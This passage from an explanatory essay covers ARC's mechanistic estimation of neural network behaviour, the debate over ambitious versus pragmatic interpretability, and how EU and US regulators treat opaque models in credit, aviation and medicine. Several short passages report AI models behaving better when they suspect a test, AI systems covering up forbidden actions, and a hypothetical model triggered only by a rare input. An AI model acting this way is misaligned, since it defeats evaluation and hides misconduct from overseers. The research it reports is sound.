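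Estimating a network's behaviour from its structure works well in wide networks because each neuron adds up many weakly related numbers, and such sums approximately follow a bell curve. For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/width<sup>*K*</sup>. Wu and colleagues proved that, for small enough target errors, their best method beats sampling by a factor that grows with the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the experiments used ReLUs. The proof bounds the average error across random networks, so the error for a particular network could be larger.

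At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports no serious attempt to optimise the code, so sampling often still takes less time to run.

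The results on rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. That many samples would usually include no instance of the event. The method still outperformed the alternatives at probabilities down to almost 1 in 57 million.

ARC has since turned the problem into a public contest. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase in network depth from 8 layers to 32 and in prizes to more than $150,000. One entrant still used sampling for the final step, but corrected part of the sampling error with a calculated average at an intermediate layer. This may be a good way to get accurate estimates, but it gives up the rule against generalising from samples.

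### Why trained networks are harder

Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and a method that drops them will miss whatever the network learned there. ARC plans to give the estimator "advice" identifying the ones that matter. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained. For these networks, the advice is a set of coefficients describing the function the network computes. Adding up their effects by brute force is feasible if the hidden layer is enormous, but ARC was still looking for an efficient way to do it at moderate widths.

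By June 2026, Winer had written that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

The finished weights alone may also not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be useless. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. An outside auditor who receives only the final weights would not have that record.

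### The doubts about safety, and ARC's reply

Critics of the programme, including a former ARC researcher, tend to accept the mathematics but question whether it will make AI safer. Deployed models are trained, and their inputs don't follow a bell curve. Better estimates might also speed up AI development, because they can serve as a training signal. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, although ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

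Even a perfect estimate of how likely a model is to misbehave could miss a dangerous behaviour. A model might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Such an input has practically zero probability under any ordinary distribution, so an accurate estimate would be practically zero too. Hilton suggests that an estimator might handle inputs defined only by such a condition, without anyone producing an example, but this is still a hope.

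Estimating the probability of a catastrophe also requires defining the catastrophe, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda. Another difficulty is that a network's weights can't be used to deduce which inputs it will receive, such as how often people will ask it about homework. Winer is content to learn such facts by sampling, because nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to us. This is less reassuring now that other AI models generate a growing share of a model's input.

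ARC's case for its approach is that few other projects would still help if existing alignment and control methods stopped working. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, its executive director, puts the chance of those methods breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation, but puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network below 50%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

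### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

ARC wants complete explanations but doesn't need people to understand them. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it. Mechanistic interpretability has usually aimed at human understanding, and its researchers disagree about how much understanding to expect.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to an MRI scan for AI and said Anthropic wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that AI might become extremely powerful before interpretability reached that goal.

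Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that current tools leave part of every network unexplained, so a search that finds no deception doesn't show there is none. He also thought testing a model from the outside was unreliable, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

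By then, his team had begun to change course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could directly help make advanced AI safe, with experiments to measure whether it was succeeding. Their motivating example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had unexpectedly shown no misbehaviour on some existing alignment tests but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some misbehaviour returned. They learned that the perfect score had been misleading, even though they had no full account of how the model worked.

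Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved the same way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who had co-led the work on attribution graphs, writes that the team historically aimed to understand networks fully, and now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors may have to inspect its internal activity directly. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

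Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave the ambitious side some encouragement in 2026 when he argued that most neurons in large language models are readable after all. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimated that about 90% had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the finding important but thinks some of the excitement was excessive, partly because the 90% is not directly comparable with the much lower figures from earlier work.

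Readable neurons would remove one obstacle to explaining large models, but they would not be enough for the kind of estimate ARC wants. Researchers can already say roughly what five of the 16 hidden neurons in the 432-parameter network do, yet running the network is still the best way to find out how often it is right.

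## What courts and safety regulators accept from opaque systems

Courts and regulators have to make decisions about opaque systems that no one can yet prove correct or fully explain. What they accept instead depends on what could go wrong. European privacy law entitles people to reasons they can contest, aviation regulators restrict the tasks a neural network may do, and the US medical device regulator relies mostly on measured performance. A system can meet any of these standards and still give a wrong answer.

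### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed the rest was a trade secret. The information it sent her even implied her credit was very good.

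In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this broke the GDPR. But when CK asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, it refused, saying Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went to a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to each item, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

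The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company that assesses a person's credit automatically must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. Under the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

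This follows from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their own point of view, which they can't do if they don't understand the reasons. If a credit agency used a neural network and sent CK the network's million weights, the disclosure would be complete and accurate, but she still couldn't tell whether she had been refused the contract because of an old address.

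The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. A company can produce such a statement for any model, however opaque, by changing one input and running the model again. If CK has lived there longer than the agency's records show, she can have the records corrected. If they are right, she can argue that a short time at one address is a poor reason to refuse someone a €10 contract.

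Such a statement covers only the change the company tried, so it doesn't guarantee that three more years would also have been enough. If several changes would have reversed the decision, the company also has some freedom to mention the least embarrassing one. But the statement is at least true of the model, whereas a feature attribution can give income a positive score when earning more would hurt the applicant. Rao's claim that some legal duties to explain may be impossible to meet is a weak objection here, because the Court requires an account of how one result came about, not a simpler copy of the whole model.

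The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. In CK's case, the agency's account of her credit contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal, and the Court held that the agency must explain the difference. She may still be unable to check the explanation herself, because the Court did not adopt the expert's list. Also, if a company says that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. However, the Court ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

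A company could also give a perfectly faithful explanation for refusing a customer who would have paid every bill.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, although the sentencing judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The tool's method was a trade secret, so Loomis could not contest how it weighed its inputs. The court reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the score had not decided the sentence. It required future reports with COMPAS scores to carry written warnings about the tool's limits.

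### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted this broadly, holding that a credit score counts as such a decision if the business receiving it relies heavily on it. Many other decisions involve both software and a person, as when a recruiter rejects an applicant an AI system ranked near the bottom.

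Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output can demand an explanation from the organisation that used the system. The current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, requires the decision to have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers listed high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services, but not those used in critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

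The organisation must explain what role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. This may require less insight into the model than the GDPR does. An employer might say that the software ranked 400 applicants, that a recruiter read the top 50 applications, and that the rejected applicant came 212th. This describes the system's role clearly without explaining the applicant's rank. It is open to argument whether it also covers "the main elements of the decision".

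It is also unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the AI Act became generally applicable. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed three sections of the Act for the listed high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, but not Article 86. However, the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. An employer could argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody has a right to an explanation.

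Another provision may delay the right further by exempting operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, the provision exempts them from the whole Act except its bans, so Article 86 would not apply to them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer might use an old recruitment tool for years without owing rejected applicants an explanation under the AI Act. The GDPR would still apply if the tool effectively made the decision.

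### Where aviation draws the line

Aviation regulators require assurance in advance, because a right to contest a decision does little to help passengers after a crash. For conventional software, engineers write down what each part must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test it against them. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its weights come from training and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

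The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed learning assurance as a substitute. Developers must show, with a level of confidence suited to the risk, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the network performs well enough on data it hasn't seen and is robust in all foreseeable conditions. They first define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the network is supposed to work. A network that finds runways in camera images might have a domain limited to daylight, certain weather and certain angles of approach. The training and test data must represent that domain. A solver proof like those for ACAS Xu could support part of the case, because it covers every input in a stated region.

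EASA describes explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system, but what it expects depends on who needs the explanation. Engineers and accident investigators need details of the model's inner workings, while a pilot needs an explanation that is relevant, easy to understand and early enough to act on. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "black box" and may then have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as with a conventional backup system.

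The strictest part of this approach limits where machine learning can be used. Aviation engineers assign each component a level from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophic accident, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA said it would initially accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B. Networks trained on labelled examples could go up to level C, and those trained on unlabelled data up to level D. Designers can sometimes give a conventional component a lower level because another component backs it up, but EASA ruled this out for items within machine-learning components.

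EASA cites limited experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives. Testing alone could do little to help. For large airliners, regulators want each type of catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the rule of three, a system would have to run for three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years, to support that figure at 95% confidence. For the type of failure associated with level C, the usual target is one in 100,000 hours, which would take 300,000 failure-free hours to support. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day could accumulate that in ten months. Testing can't show that conventional software meets the stricter targets either, but there regulators can rely on the link between requirements and code.

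Much of this framework is not yet binding. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aviation, and EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a further proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. A new edition of the guidance extends it to symbolic AI and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA took comments on the new edition until August (EASA, 2026) and still described both documents as proposals in September (EASA, 2026).

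EASA's September paper also says that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, EASA wants the tool assessed to a standard that reflects the risk. An opaque program that suggests maintenance schedules could therefore avoid assessment if a separate process checked every schedule. EASA has also noticed that aviation's safety standards are pushing some developers back towards knowledge-based AI, the family MYCIN belonged to.

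### Performance evidence for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them for reading medical images. The FDA generally doesn't require explanations of a device's individual results. The developer describes the algorithm, the data and the intended use, and supplies evidence of how well the device works.

Most of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the developer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This means the new device has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. The older device does not have to use AI. If nothing similar is on sale and the risk is low or moderate, the developer can use the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the new device is itself safe and effective. The riskiest devices need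 full premarket approval.

In 2018 the FDA used its De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which detects eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. It was the first device of its kind that could give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its developers tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. They had agreed in advance that it must detect more than 85% of patients with the condition and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. Among the 819 patients whose results could be analysed, it detected 173 of the 198 who had the condition (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't (90%).

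This is a statistical guarantee about a population. Because the trial included only 198 affected patients, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 82 to 92%, and the figures apply only to patients and cameras like those in the trial. A patient with a clear result can't learn from them whether she is among the roughly one in eight affected people whom the device misses.

Explanations can affect whether the FDA regulates medical software at all. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and patient data behind the recommendation may qualify for this exemption. Software that analyses medical images cannot, however good its explanations are. US law therefore sometimes accepts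 an explanation that doctors can review instead of requiring developers to prove the software's performance to the regulator.

The main weakness of this system is the quality of the evidence. Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford examined public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2020. Of these summaries, 126 reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the device was in use. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a reported prospective study, and only 17 of the 130 summaries mentioned how the device performed for different demographic groups. Tinglong Dai and colleagues reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and a disproportionate number involved devices without reported clinical validation.

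Retraining an opaque model changes it and can also invalidate earlier tests. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a developer's plan for future changes. The plan describes what the developer may alter, how it will test each new version and what results the version must achieve. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers report results for relevant subgroups and, where appropriate, plan to monitor performance after release. Monitoring can reveal that a device has become less accurate at a particular hospital, but usually only after it has made mistakes there.

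### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks regulators should not settle for explanations of opaque models in high-stakes decisions. In a widely cited 2019 paper, she argued that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because a completely faithful one could replace it. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell which ones. She prefers models that people can read directly and disputes the common assumption that these are less accurate.

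One of her examples concerns COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case. She and her colleagues trained a model on criminal records from Florida that predicts a new arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

The rule list predicts no arrest for anyone who matches none of its rules. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could contest its prediction in court by correcting the number of offences or arguing that age should not count. The algorithm that found the rules also proves that no other list of the same type achieves a better balance of accuracy and brevity on the training data. That proof covers only past records, and both the rules and COMPAS are wrong about roughly a third of people.

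The best evidence for Rudin's view may be a mistake that ordinary testing would have missed. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, often in intensive care. A system that sent them home would have removed the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, which they assumed had learned the same pattern.

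Testing the network at other hospitals might not have exposed the problem, because those hospitals would also have given asthma patients extra care, and the prediction was correct as long as nobody acted on it. A trial in which doctors acted on the prediction could have revealed the danger, but it would have put patients at risk.

### The case for validation

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the opposing case in 2021. They agree with Rudin that current methods for explaining opaque models are unreliable for individual decisions. In their example, a heat map shows which part of a chest X-ray most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but that part contains both useful and irrelevant detail, and the map doesn't show which the model used. Doctors tend to assume that the model relied on what they would have relied on. Explanations can help developers find faults, but Ghassemi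 and her colleagues think thorough testing, including at hospitals that didn't supply the training data, protects patients better. Medicine already accepts drugs on this basis. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without a settled account of how it works, because they had good evidence of its effects.

Later evidence supports much of this. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, a deliberately biased AI model made hospital clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and heat maps that should have exposed the bias didn't significantly help. A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, with more than 100,000 women, is an example of strong validation. Radiologists using an opaque AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44% fewer images to read. Final results in 2026 showed that no more cancers appeared between screenings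 than in the standard group, which no explanation of the network could have established.

Simple models need testing too. One widely used sepsis warning system used a form of logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, although its developer kept the details private. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the system on more than 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of sepsis cases and was far less accurate overall than the developer had reported.

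Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a readable model can match an opaque one at a given task. The table shows the chance that each model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first two rows come from a 2015 reanalysis of the pneumonia data by Rich Caruana and colleagues, and the other two come from a 2024 study that Rudin co-authored.

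| Prediction | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Breast cancer within one year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Breast cancer within five years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

On tables of patient data, the interpretable models performed as well as the opaque ones. They were additive models that also included some pairs of features. On mammograms, the interpretable model performed worse than the opaque network, even though it was only partly interpretable. It kept the network's early layers and based its prediction on differences between the left and right breast.

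Rudin's position is strongest for credit, bail and similar decisions, where the data usually come in tables and people most need to contest the result. In medical imaging, a readable model that misses more cancers is hard to defend if a good trial supports the opaque one. The asthma example shows the risk of relying on tests on past data when a prediction will change how people are treated.

Rudin's milder proposal would require anyone selling an opaque model for high-stakes use to report the accuracy of the best readable alternative. This would fit easily into a system based on performance evidence, like the FDA's. A hospital choosing a breast cancer model would then see both the opaque model's 0.84 and the readable model's 0.79, and could decide whether being able to follow the prediction was worth the lower score.
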